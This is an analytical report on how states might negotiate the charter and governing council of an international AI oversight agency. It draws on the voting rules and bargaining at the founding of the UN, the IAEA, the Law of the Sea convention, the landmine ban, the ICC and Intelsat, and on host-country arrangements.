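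When adoption requires two thirds of the states "present and voting", abstentions do not count. If 150 states attend and 60 abstain, 60 of the remaining 90 could adopt the charter, which is only 40 per cent of the conference. The Law of the Sea conference prevented this by requiring the two thirds to include a majority of the states participating in the session, which in this example would be at least 76.

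Under consensus, the chair declares a text adopted if no delegation formally objects. This is easier to reach than unanimity, because a reluctant state can stay silent. Every state has the same right to object, but a small state that holds up a conference alone comes under much more pressure than a great power does.

Delayed voting combines the two methods. Delegates must seek consensus first and can vote only once they have formally decided that the search has failed. When a substantive matter first came up for a vote at the Law of the Sea conference, the president could put the vote off for up to ten days to seek agreement, and had to if fifteen delegations asked. The conference could decide whether its efforts had failed only after that delay, and the decision needed two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the participating states. An isolated state has a reason to compromise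 because it can eventually be outvoted, and the majority has a reason to listen to it because they can't vote right away.

Because the choice between these methods can decide the outcome, states fight over it first. Under Article 9, a power that wants consensus needs two thirds of the conference to agree, so just over a third can block the change. That power will find it easier to have consensus written into the mandate before the conference opens. The UN General Assembly did this for the Law of the Sea conference in November 1973, with a "gentleman's agreement" that delegates would not vote on substance until they had exhausted all efforts at consensus.

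The conference then spent much of its first session arguing about procedure. The United Nations' *13th plenary meeting* (1973), the record of the session's last day, shows delegates disagreeing about what majority was needed to adopt the voting rules. Venezuela and Algeria wanted a simple majority, while Australia wanted two thirds. The American delegate said that voting must be a last resort. The Chinese delegate objected that a few countries might settle the rules in private and present them to the rest as already decided, and the Canadian delegate complained of an implied threat that some delegations might not attend.

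They agreed to decide by 27 June 1974, by a simple majority unless the conference classed the question as important. They adopted the rules by consensus on that day. The prospect of losing a vote had probably helped them reach agreement.

### A veto that survived its opponents

The great powers' 1944 draft of the UN Charter left out the Security Council's voting rule because they couldn't agree on it at Dumbarton Oaks. The Soviet Union had insisted on a veto even in disputes to which it was a party, and the others had refused. Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed at Yalta that each permanent member could block any substantive decision, including the use of force, but would have to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes.

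James argues that the leaders of all four drafting powers wanted a veto and disagreed only about when a party to a dispute should abstain. Truman later wrote that the US Senate would not have accepted a charter without a veto. Popular histories nonetheless often blame Stalin for it.

The other delegations proposed hundreds of amendments. Australia's Herbert Evatt, who led the opposition, accepted a veto over military action but not over attempts at conciliation. On 22 May the smaller states sent the great powers 23 written questions about how the veto would work. The questions achieved more than most of the amendments because the answers showed that the great powers disagreed. The Soviet delegation claimed a veto even over whether the Council could discuss a dispute. Truman's envoy raised the matter with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin dropped the claim.

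One of the smaller states' questions backfired. They asked who would decide whether a matter was procedural and therefore free of the veto, and the great powers replied that this decision would also be subject to the veto.

Evatt's amendment then lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions and 5 states absent. Evatt noted in a cable home (*Evatt to Chifley*, 1945) that Belgium, Canada and India had abstained although they had declared support for Australia's general position. Even if all 20 states that abstained or were absent had backed him, he would have had 30 votes out of 50, short of two thirds.

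The veto article passed in committee by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. If the 15 had voted against it, it would have failed, because it needed 32 of the 47 votes. The smaller states could therefore have blocked the veto, though they could not have replaced it. They held back because they believed the great powers would abandon the organisation. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, told them that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the charter. He then ripped up his copy of the draft.

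The great powers had other advantages. American codebreakers were reading many delegations' cables. France had presented itself as a champion of the smaller states, but after American encouragement it accepted a permanent seat with a veto. James, following the historian Stephen Schlesinger, traces the campaign's gradual collapse to that decision. The same could happen at an AI conference if a leading middle power dropped its objections in return for a reserved council seat.

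The smaller states did win a larger role for the General Assembly and more attention to living standards and employment, according to Australian Geographic's *Defining Moments in Australian History*. The great powers cared less about these parts of the charter.

### A small group first, then eighty states

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953. The State Department's draft *History of IAEA Negotiations* covers the bilateral talks with the Soviet Union first, then the multilateral talks. The United States wrote the statute with seven other governments that had uranium or nuclear technology: Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal.

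When other states complained that they had too little chance to comment, the eight promised a full conference. To prepare for it, they brought the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil into the drafting. The twelve met in Washington for eighteen sessions between February and April 1956. Their hardest question was who should sit on the agency's board.

The twelve also decided which countries to invite. *Atomic Energy Control*, a newspaper report from that June, said they had agreed to invite 87 nations, with a footnote recording Soviet, Czechoslovak and Indian reservations about inviting Vietnam, South Korea and Nationalist China. The government in Beijing was not invited and did not join the agency until 1984.

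At the conference, which opened in New York on 20 September 1956, India tried to weaken the safeguards, the inspections meant to stop states from diverting nuclear material to weapons. India feared the safeguards would keep poorer countries dependent on richer ones. The two-thirds rule for amendments made weakening them hard, but India won a concession that let states keep the plutonium they needed for peaceful work and required them to deposit only the surplus with the agency.

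All 82 states supported the final text and 70 signed it on 26 October, according to *Atoms for Peace*, a Michigan Law Review article. The twelve drafters kept their influence during the transition. All of them sat on the commission that prepared the agency's first meetings, and the conference chose only six more members.

Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought the most significant thing about the negotiations was that they succeeded. They did so largely because, before the other seventy states saw the draft, Washington and Moscow had agreed on the main points and India, the state most likely to lead an opposition, had helped write it.

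An AI conference could copy this order, but it would have a harder task because the agency's inspectors would have to start with American and Chinese data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree readily on IAEA inspections because these would mostly happen in other countries. The IAEA could inspect only projects that it assisted or that states put under its safeguards, so neither country had to open its weapons plants.

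### Nine years of looking for consensus

The Law of the Sea conference followed two failures. In 1960, a proposal on the width of territorial waters and fishing zones fell one vote short of two thirds, and the conference ended without an agreement. According to Sellars in *Many a Slip*, India, Chile and Ecuador played decisive roles in that defeat. The two-thirds rule prevented any single state from blocking the text, but a coalition still could.

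In the 1970s, delegates therefore negotiated all the subjects as a package deal, so that a state could, for example, accept a loss on fishing in return for a gain on navigation through straits. States could not opt out of parts of the finished convention unless it expressly allowed them to. The package approach made trades easier, but it also made a bad article harder to fix, because any change might upset a bargain elsewhere.

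The United States had years to shape the package. But after Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, his administration reopened the rules on deep-sea mining that earlier American negotiators had largely accepted. It wanted fewer limits on production, no compulsory transfer of mining technology and more say for the states whose companies would do the mining.

By April 1982 delegations had submitted 30 amendments. The president, Tommy Koh of Singapore, put off voting for eight days to seek agreement (United Nations, 1982). Hungary's delegate said his government would reject any amendment that clearly conflicted with the main parts of the package (United Nations, *173rd meeting*, 1982). States withdrew most of the amendments, and the conference voted down the rest.

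In the final days, the chairman of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, said the group would accept some concessions that went further than it liked if the conference adopted the whole text by consensus, according to a United Nations record. The United States asked for a recorded vote. On 30 April the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Harley, a barrister writing in a maritime law journal, reported that the United States voted against it and that Britain, Italy, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained.

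The search for consensus gave the United States nearly a decade of influence over the text but did not bind the next president. An AI negotiation that ran past an American election would face the same risk. It would also struggle to keep up with the technology, since nine years is several generations of AI systems.

### A conference for supporters only

In May 1996, a conference that worked by consensus produced only weak restrictions on anti-personnel landmines, and the campaign to ban them then moved to a new forum. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, reported that the United States would have preferred to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. That body also works by consensus, so Russia or China could have blocked a ban there.

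Canada and its partners chose their own rules for negotiating the landmine ban. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) describes the process from inside the Red Cross delegation. Austria circulated three drafts of the treaty and revised them after meetings that over a hundred governments attended. In June 1997, 156 states came to Brussels, where 97 signed a declaration in favour of a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final conference in Oslo that September, though others could attend as observers. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide.

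This filter largely settled the result before the conference opened. The United States had to endorse a comprehensive ban to get a vote, and it then asked for exceptions. It wanted an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay for some obligations, permission to keep a weapon that scattered anti-personnel and anti-tank mines together, and a right to withdraw if attacked.

Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that African states made up about a third of the participants and together could deny the exceptions the United States wanted a two-thirds majority. The American delegation withdrew rather than force a vote it would lose. The chairman, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, never called a vote, but because he could have, he was able to look for the majority's position instead of one that everybody would accept.

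Delegates also had a tactical reason to refuse. They told Velin that China and Russia would not sign any clear ban, so weakening the text might bring in only one great power while defeating the treaty's purpose. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said that states that favoured a ban "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation, according to the Arms Control Association.

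One drawback of refusal took almost thirty years to become clear. According to the encyclopedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania began to withdraw from the treaty in 2025 and have since left. All five border Russia, which never joined. If a rival stays outside an AI agreement, the agreement's members may eventually face similar pressure to leave.

### Outvoting the United States in Rome

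The Rome conference began in June 1998 with a draft that still contained more than a thousand passages in brackets. After almost five weeks, the conference's bureau, the officers around the Canadian chair Philippe Kirsch, put together a final package. *The Birth of the International Criminal Court* credits the bureau with a leading role in producing it. Kirsch asked delegates to consider the package as a whole because its balance was delicate.

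The package contained concessions to the great powers. States could opt out of the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years, and the UN Security Council had a role in the court's work, as The Irish Times' *War crimes court vote goes against Washington* reported. The United States proposed a further concession, under which the court could act over a state outside the treaty only with that state's consent. This would have protected American soldiers abroad.

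The conference never voted on that proposal. Norway moved that delegates take no action on it, and the motion passed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. A similar motion, which passed by 114 votes to 16 with 20 abstentions, blocked India's amendments, including one to add nuclear weapons to the list of banned weapons. Many delegations that disliked some part of the package seem to have feared that one successful amendment would lead to dozens of others.

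The statute then passed by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. At the request of the United States, the count did not record how each state voted, but the American, Chinese and Israeli delegates said they had voted against it. China argued that the conference should have adopted the statute by consensus, according to the United Nations. Israel's delegate complained that lack of time and intense public pressure had pushed aside the rights of states in negotiating a treaty.

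### What a majority can do to a great power

A great power that threatens to withhold its agreement has less leverage under a two-thirds rule than under consensus, as the United States found in the negotiations on the landmine ban in Oslo and the International Criminal Court in Rome. But it joined neither treaty, and an AI charter adopted the same way without the United States would leave out most of the computing power that the agency was meant to oversee.

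A great power is more likely to join an agency if it helps to draft the founding text, but its involvement does not guarantee that it will join. In the two bodies that had both superpowers as members from the start, the UN and the IAEA, the great powers had agreed on the main points before the other states met. However, the United States helped to write the Law of the Sea convention for years and still voted against it.

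States that lose arguments at a conference also sometimes join. Britain and France wanted a weaker court than many delegations at Rome did, but they voted for the package and later ratified it, with France using the seven-year opt-out. Britain, Italy, Germany and Russia joined the Law of the Sea Convention after its mining rules changed in 1994. Limited concessions can evidently bring in powers with limited objections, but they are less likely to win over a power that objects to outside inspection itself.

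A fair voting rule helps only delegations that would rather have no charter than the one proposed. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, for example, the smaller states had enough votes to block the veto article in the UN Charter but let it pass.

### Rules an AI conference could adopt

A conference could share control of the first text by electing a drafting group of about fifteen states, chosen by region. The United States and China would each have one seat, and neither would chair it. Where members disagreed, the group would print their alternatives side by side so that no version counted as the default. This would slow the negotiations, as starting without a draft slowed the Law of the Sea conference. The two powers might still dominate the group, because they would bring most of the technical experts.

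The conference could require a two-thirds vote both to adopt a contested article and to amend it, as the San Francisco conference did. The drafters would then have to win support for their wording instead of relying on the difficulty of changing it. But just over a third of the states could remove the inspection article by voting against it, which would leave the agency with nothing to do. Delegates could reduce that risk by voting on inspection and the benefits that come with it, such as shared computing power, as a single item.

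Before any vote, the conference could require the drafters to answer written questions about what each article would allow the agency to do. This takes little effort and favours small delegations, which may lack the staff to write amendments. But the answers may commit the great powers to a harsher reading than they would otherwise have insisted on, as happened in 1945 with the question about procedural matters.

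A rule on staff could require the UN to appoint the secretariat and limit any one country to a tenth of its posts. But the people who understand frontier AI systems are concentrated in the United States and China, so a strict limit might leave the secretariat unable to check what those two delegations told it. An exception for technical advisers would help, provided they did not write the text.

Small groups could meet in private as long as every delegation had the resulting text, in all official languages, for seven days before a vote. Under that rule, Singapore could not have made its complaint. But the Rome package may have survived because delegations had no time to renegotiate it. A week would also give a great power time to press each wavering government separately.

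A conference could also promise a vote on any amendment with ten sponsors, so that a majority could not block an unwelcome proposal without voting on it, as it did in Rome. However, separate votes on amendments might undo a package deal. The votes could be secret, which would make it harder to punish a small state for its vote or to check whether it had kept a promise to sell it. But secrecy would also prevent the state's parliament and citizens from checking how their delegates voted.

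The Law of the Sea rules are the best starting point for adopting the charter, with a deadline added for reaching consensus. Delegates would seek consensus until a fixed date, wait another ten days, and then vote on the charter. Adoption would require two thirds of those voting, including a majority of the states taking part. The invitation would state this rule so that nobody could spend the first session fighting over it. A state that opposed the agency could wait for the deadline, but it could not stop the charter's adoption alone.

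Washington or Beijing might well refuse an invitation on these terms, since the American delegation resisted voting in 1973 and the Chinese delegation did in 1998. To persuade them to attend, the conveners could, for example, require consensus only on the articles about inspecting military facilities and a two-thirds vote on everything else. Each power would then try to classify as much of its AI industry as possible as military.

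## Dividing votes in the agency's governing council

The conference votes on the charter once, but the governing council would keep voting for as long as the agency lasted, deciding which data centres to inspect and what to do about a state that broke the rules. States negotiating seats on such a body tend to bargain over percentages of the vote, which are easy to compare, but a member's percentage can be a poor guide to how often its vote will change the outcome.

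Luxembourg in the early European Economic Community is an extreme example. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Community's Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg had almost 6 per cent of the votes, far more than its share of the population, yet its vote could never change the result on these proposals. The other five members each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favour always added up to an even number. If they had 12 or more, the proposal passed without Luxembourg, and if they had 10 or fewer, Luxembourg's one vote was not enough to pass it.

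### Measuring voting power

The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote matters. The American lawyer John Banzhaf published it in 1965 to show that weighted voting on county boards could leave some members with no influence. To calculate it, list every coalition with enough votes to reach the quota. In each one, mark the members it could not lose without falling below the quota. These members are critical. If member *i* is critical in cᵢ coalitions and there are *n* members, then:

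Banzhaf share of member *i* = cᵢ ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Luxembourg's share was zero. To calculate the Shapley-Shubik index, a common alternative, one takes every order in which members could join a coalition one at a time and counts how often each member's votes bring the total up to the quota.

Suppose a council has five members: A and B with 30 votes each, C with 20, and D and E with 10 each. Fourteen coalitions can pass a proposal if the quota is 51 votes, but only nine can if it is 67.

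| Coalition | Votes | Critical at a quota of 51 | Critical at a quota of 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 60 | A, B | loses |
| A, C, D | 60 | A, C, D | loses |
| A, C, E | 60 | A, C, E | loses |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D | loses |
| B, C, E | 60 | B, C, E | loses |
| A, B, D | 70 | A, B | A, B, D |
| A, B, E | 70 | A, B | A, B, E |
| A, C, D, E | 70 | A, C | A, C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | 70 | B, C | B, C, D, E |
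| A, B, C | 80 | A, B | A, B, C |
| A, B, D, E | 80 | A, B | A, B |
| A, B, C, D | 90 | nobody | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | nobody | A, B |
| All five | 100 | nobody | nobody |

At a quota of 51, A and B are critical eight times each, C six times, and D and E twice each, out of 26 in all. Their Banzhaf shares are therefore about 31, 31, 23, 8 and 8 per cent. At 67, the counts are seven, seven, three, three and three, and the shares are about 30, 30, 13, 13 and 13 per cent. The higher quota hardly affects A and B, but it cuts C's power almost in half. C still has twice as many votes as D, but the extra ten no longer give it more power.

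With a quota of 51, A and B can pass anything without the others, as the United States and China might if they made a private deal, but raising the quota to 67 means they need a third member. Neither can block a proposal alone at 67, because the other four members have 70 votes, but either can block one with the support of any other member.

So a large member that controlled D's vote would have a veto. The Banzhaf index doesn't account for this because it treats every coalition as equally likely, whereas in a real council some members depend on others for trade or protection. The index also doesn't show when a quota is so high that the council can hardly agree on anything, because the shares add up to 100 per cent at any quota.

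### Rules that favour different states

If each country has one vote, a citizen of a small country has far more influence than a citizen of a large one. Giving countries votes in proportion to population would overcorrect, as the British scientist Lionel Penrose showed in 1946. A citizen can influence the council only by changing her own country's vote. If *N* people vote independently, and each is as likely to vote yes as no, the chance that any given voter decides the result is about √(2/π*N*). This is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country with a hundred million.

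If one country has a hundred times as many voters as another, each of its voters has a tenth of the chance of deciding the national result. The larger country therefore needs ten times the power in the council to give citizens of both countries equal influence. Under Penrose's rule, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population. This favours small and medium-sized countries compared with votes in proportion to population.

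Under a square-root rule, China and India would each get about twice as much power as the United States, which is one reason Washington would be unlikely to accept it. The rule also assumes that people in the same country vote independently, which they do not, and that they choose their government in competitive elections, which is not true of China. Poland campaigned for a square-root rule in the European Union in 2007 and lost.

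The EU instead chose a double majority. Most proposals in the Council of the EU need the support of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Counting population helps Germany and France, while counting states helps the many small members. Medium-sized members such as Poland gain least because they are neither populous nor numerous, and middle powers could be in the same position in an AI agency. An AI agency might count states and computing power. With its three quarters of the computing power, the United States could meet a two-thirds threshold on that count by itself, and other states could not meet it without the United States. Only the count of states would then prevent the United States from passing any proposal it wanted.

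A cap on any one member's votes would help the other members, but it would remove that member's veto only if it were low enough. If decisions required two thirds of the votes, a 40 per cent cap would deny a member a majority but leave it a veto, while a 30 per cent cap would deny it both. The capped state would probably object that it was paying for, or submitting to, far more than its share of the agency's work.

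A council can be divided into chambers of states with similar interests. Since the 1994 changes to the seabed mining rules, the International Seabed Authority's council has had four. Large consumers of minerals, exporters of the same minerals and investors in seabed mining each have a chamber of four states, and the developing countries among the other members form the fourth chamber. When consensus fails, a substantive decision needs two thirds of the council, and a majority of any chamber can block it, so three investor states are enough to stop a decision. This favours small groups with a strong common interest. If an AI council had a four-member chamber for the states with the most computing power, the United States and China together would need a third state to block a proposal there.

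Designated seats favour technically advanced states without giving them extra votes. The IAEA's board has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13 as the most advanced in nuclear technology, worldwide or in their region, and the agency's general conference elects the other 22. Each member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority. In September 2005 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement by 22 votes to 1, with Russia and China, which had no veto, abstaining.

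Deciding which countries are most advanced can be political. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave South Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although apartheid South Africa had the more advanced nuclear programme. An AI agency could easily designate the United States and China, but Britain, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada could each make a case for the next few seats.

### How Intelsat cut the American vote

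Under Intelsat's interim agreement of 1964, each member voted in proportion to its share of the costs. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), a note in an American law journal, lists the original shares. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each, while fifteen others split the remaining 18.4. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the shares were based on estimates of telephone traffic. Long-distance domestic calls counted too, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico increased the American share.

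Most decisions needed only a majority, which the United States had by itself. But *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) listed fourteen matters that needed more support, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellites. On these, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points, so the United States needed votes from its partners. The partners had only 39 points between them and could not pass anything without the United States.

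Australia, Canada and Japan had 8.5 points together, so the United States needed at least one European vote to reach the 12.5 points of extra support required. If the committee could not agree on certain urgent matters within sixty days, the requirement fell to exactly 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions for two months but could not stop them if Australia, Canada and Japan all sided with the United States. Britain had 8.4 points, slightly too few to meet the lower requirement alone.

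States that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent of the votes in total, which guaranteed the United States at least 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1 per cent, but the 61 per cent in the original list is more likely to be right, because a share of 60.1 per cent could have fallen to just below half.

*Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), the definitive agreement that took effect in 1973, limited each governor on Intelsat's board to 40 per cent of the votes. It divided any excess equally among the other governors, which helped the smallest most in proportion to their votes. If one governor was entitled to 50 per cent and there were twenty others, each of the twenty would gain half a percentage point. A governor with 1 per cent would then have 1.5 per cent.

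The board could make a substantive decision in two ways. At least four governors with two thirds of the votes could approve it, though a member with 40 per cent of the votes could block this alone. Alternatively, all but three of the governors could approve it, however many votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. The second method did more than the cap to remove the American veto.

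The interim agreement required the United States to call a conference on new terms by early 1969, but it did not promise anyone a larger share of the votes. It also remained in force until a new agreement replaced it, so the United States could have kept its majority longer by rejecting every proposal. The United States probably had several reasons for not doing so.

According to Forethought, the United States already expected when it signed in 1964 that it would lose its dominant position. It accepted the later renegotiation in exchange for quick agreement on terms that suited it, and by 1969 it had the global satellite system it wanted. It also built the system partly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War, which required other governments to take part willingly and to build or permit ground stations. Meanwhile, European governments were paying for their own satellites,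 and the Soviet Union was preparing a rival network.

Comsat, a private American company, had managed Intelsat from the start. Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, said in an interview on the website COMSAT History that the central issue was whether to internationalise Intelsat, which had been "very much a creature of the United States". He dated the breakthrough to May 1970, when Japan and Australia offered a package of compromises. Comsat's management role ended in 1979, after a transition.

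An AI charter could copy this by giving the United States a large vote on interim terms, though its partners might have little bargaining power left when the talks reopened. Guerreschi, in *An International AI Development Authority in Geneva?*, suggests giving richer, more populous and more powerful states extra voting weight for a fixed number of years, while poorer countries improved literacy and internet access. If the charter set the end date, the favoured states could not keep their advantage by stalling a renegotiation, but they would have a stronger reason to refuse the charter.

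### What 52 per cent would buy

MacAskill's proposed AGI project, which he bases on Intelsat, would give votes in proportion to equity. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. The project would reserve 10 per cent for countries in good standing, meaning those that comply with its limits on training, whether or not they join. It would divide half of this equally among those countries and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would get no votes.

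Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Its Banzhaf share would be 100 per cent and everyone else's would be zero, as Luxembourg's was. China could buy the whole 23 per cent and still have no influence over these decisions.

Major decisions include which company develops AGI, when to release a model, what values to give it and how to enforce the rules. The main text of MacAskill's Forethought note requires these decisions to have both two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight, but it makes a large difference if companies buy much of the equity, because their shares would carry no votes and everyone else's percentage of the vote would rise.

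The draft is also unclear about whether the 10 per cent reserved for countries in good standing carries votes. It says that votes follow equity, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members have. The figures below are this report's calculations from MacAskill's percentages, and they assume that the United States gets none of the reserved 10 per cent.

| Who buys the 23 per cent | Does the reserved 10 per cent vote? | American share of the votes | Can the United States reach two thirds alone? |
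|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52 ÷ 100 = 52.0% | No |
| Countries | No | 52 ÷ 90 = 57.8% | No |
| Companies | Yes | 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% | Yes |
| Companies | No | 52 ÷ 67 = 77.6% | Yes |

The United States could get two thirds of the votes even if companies did not buy all of the shares on sale. Company purchases of 22 per cent would be enough if the reserved shares carried votes, and 12 per cent would be enough if they did not. American technology firms could afford this more easily than most governments. Under the draft treaty, two thirds of the votes would let the United States make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty.

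The United States could not do this under the founders' test. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, and New Zealand's agreement would count for as much as Japan's. The United States would therefore need five of the other eight, and any four of them could stop it. This would protect those eight much better than their 15 per cent of the votes.

If companies bought all the shares on sale, and the reserved shares voted, the founders' test would reduce the American Banzhaf share on major decisions from 100 per cent to about 25 per cent and give each of the other founders about 9 per cent. These figures understate American power, because nothing could pass without the United States. It would also need to persuade only five governments, all of which either share intelligence with it or depend on it for military protection.

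MacAskill's main argument for an American majority is that it is feasible. The United States already leads in AI and could probably develop AGI alone or with its own companies, so the realistic alternative is a project in which other countries have no say. An American majority would also allow quick decisions. He admits that a small founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible way to share any control. The founders would also have means of restraint besides votes, such as access to kill switches.

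This argument is reasonable for an American-led project to build AGI, but weaker for an inspectorate, because enforcement is one of the major decisions and the United States would always have enough votes to block action against itself. American allies might accept that in exchange for a share in AGI, but China would have little reason to let such a body inspect its data centres.

The charter could at least close the loophole in the vote count by using the rule from Intelsat's interim agreement. If a major decision needed 12.5 points more than the largest member's votes, the United States would need other members' support to pass one, however many shares the companies bought, though it would still have a veto.

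### Two councils from the same institute

MIRI's researchers have proposed two very different councils for halting the development of superintelligence. In the one that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China would be the first members and would decide by consensus. Each could also veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agency day to day. In any member country, a training run large enough to need monitoring would require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The council could invite other states to its discussions without giving them a vote.

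MIRI's other draft, *Article III* on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. A conference of all the parties, with one vote each, would elect the other ten from across the world's regions for two-year terms. Most decisions would need a majority of the council, but appointing or removing the director-general would need two thirds.

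A two-thirds vote would require ten of the council's fifteen votes, so the five permanent members would be one vote short of blocking it by themselves. Each permanent member would have the same Banzhaf share as any elected member, one fifteenth. Permanent members would still never have to stand for election, while India and Japan would. This helps Britain, France and Russia most, because their computing power alone would not earn them a seat.

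Under the draft, members could also block decisions by staying away. The council could meet only if ten members attended, so any six could prevent a vote. The five permanent members would need just one ally to do this. A charter could avoid the problem by letting a second meeting go ahead with whoever turned up if too few members attended the first.

The director-general could tighten technical limits immediately in an emergency, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved them. Members would have 24 hours to seek consensus and would then vote. This procedure is a much faster version of the delayed voting at the Law of the Sea conference, and it suits a fast-changing technology. The emergency power would give the director-general considerable influence, so the two-thirds vote to appoint one would be among the council's most important decisions.

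The fifteen-member council is closer to an agency that no single great power controls, since neither the United States nor China could pass or block anything alone. But a majority could order inspections of American data centres over American objections, and the United States might stay out for that reason. Scher and colleagues' council would be easier for both powers to accept. However, it approves inspections of their facilities by consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own. Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence services to watch the other.

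### Voting to stop an inspection

Under both MIRI drafts, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, which goes ahead only if the council approves it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it within twelve hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote.

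To stop an inspection under this rule, a state needs 31 other members to vote against the inspection. In MIRI's fifteen-member council, it would need only enough members to vote no or abstain to prevent a majority. A small state that suspected a great power of cheating would gain more from a rule that lets inspections go ahead when the council fails to agree than from several extra votes.

The United States and China both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so they have accepted inspections that neither can veto. But chemical weapons were of limited military value to them, whereas frontier AI is central to their economies and military plans. A rival could also request an inspection to see trade secrets or unreleased models. The convention addresses a similar worry by letting the inspected state negotiate what inspectors may see once they arrive, which gives it some chance to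 hide things. The procedure also depends on a state being willing to accuse another, and no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

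## Choosing the host city

Founders need to choose a city to host the founding conference for a few weeks or months, and a headquarters city for the agency, which will need it for decades. In past treaties, states made these choices separately. They negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute in Washington and New York and then put the agency in Vienna. They negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention in Geneva, signed it in Paris, and placed its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague.

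The conference needs a host country that will admit every delegation and a city that poor states can afford. The country that houses the agency must leave its staff and files alone for decades, even when its government changes. A government that wants to host the agency permanently has reason to treat the conference well, but also to steer the charter towards terms that suit it.

### What a host controls

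The host country decides who enters. It can refuse a delegate a visa, delay the visa until the important debate is over, or limit how far the delegate may travel. It supplies the building, the police outside and most of the guards, technicians and drivers, who remain subject to its laws after the delegates go home. It can also expel diplomats, as Austria did in February 2023 when it expelled four Russians, two of whom worked at Russia's mission to the UN organisations in Vienna.

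The best-known visa refusals are American. In November 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York. Secretary of State George Shultz cited the PLO's links to terrorism. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to move its debate on Palestine to Geneva, where Arafat spoke on 13 December. The next day he renounced terrorism at a press conference, and the United States agreed to open talks with the PLO.

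In August 2025, shortly before the Assembly met, the State Department refused or revoked the visas of the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and about 80 other officials. This time the Assembly stayed in New York and voted 145 to 5 to let Abbas speak by video. The refusal did less harm to the United States than the one in 1988 because the meeting did not move. Abbas still lost the chance to talk informally with other leaders in person.

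Under the 1947 agreement between the United States and the UN, American officials must not obstruct travel to the headquarters by members' representatives or invited guests, regardless of US relations with their governments. But Congress added a national security reservation when it approved the agreement, and the US government relies on it to refuse visas. The UN rejects that interpretation and has complained about refusals for decades without taking one to arbitration.

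Other hosts differ in how they treat delegates they dislike. In December 2022 Poland kept Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, out of a meeting in Łódź of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), to which Russia belongs. Two months later Austria gave visas to Russian members of parliament who were under EU sanctions to attend a meeting of the OSCE's parliamentary assembly in Vienna, saying its obligations as a host required this.

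### What the host-state agreement must contain

Delegates cannot rely on a general treaty to protect them. States adopted a convention on delegations to international organisations and conferences in 1975, but it has never taken effect, and the United States, Switzerland and Austria have not ratified it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the host-state agreement, the treaty between a conference or organisation and the country it sits in. For an AI conference, it would need at least these terms:

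- Entry: the host admits everyone a participating government names, including technical advisers, without charge and within a fixed time such as ten days. It does so even if it has no relations with that government.
- Immunity: nobody can arrest or sue delegates for what they say, write or vote for, even after the conference ends. Interpreters and other local staff have the same protection for their official work, so the host's police cannot question them about it.
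- Premises: police enter only with the consent of the conference's president, but must protect the building from outside. Delegates' papers and equipment pass through customs unopened.
- Expulsion: the host can expel a delegate only for serious abuse outside official duties. It must first give its reasons to the conference, and the delegate's government can send a replacement.
- Disputes: arbitrators appointed before the opening rule within days, because a case that takes six months is no use to a five-week conference.
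- Relocation: if the host breaks these terms, delegates can vote to move to a reserve city that has already agreed to take them.

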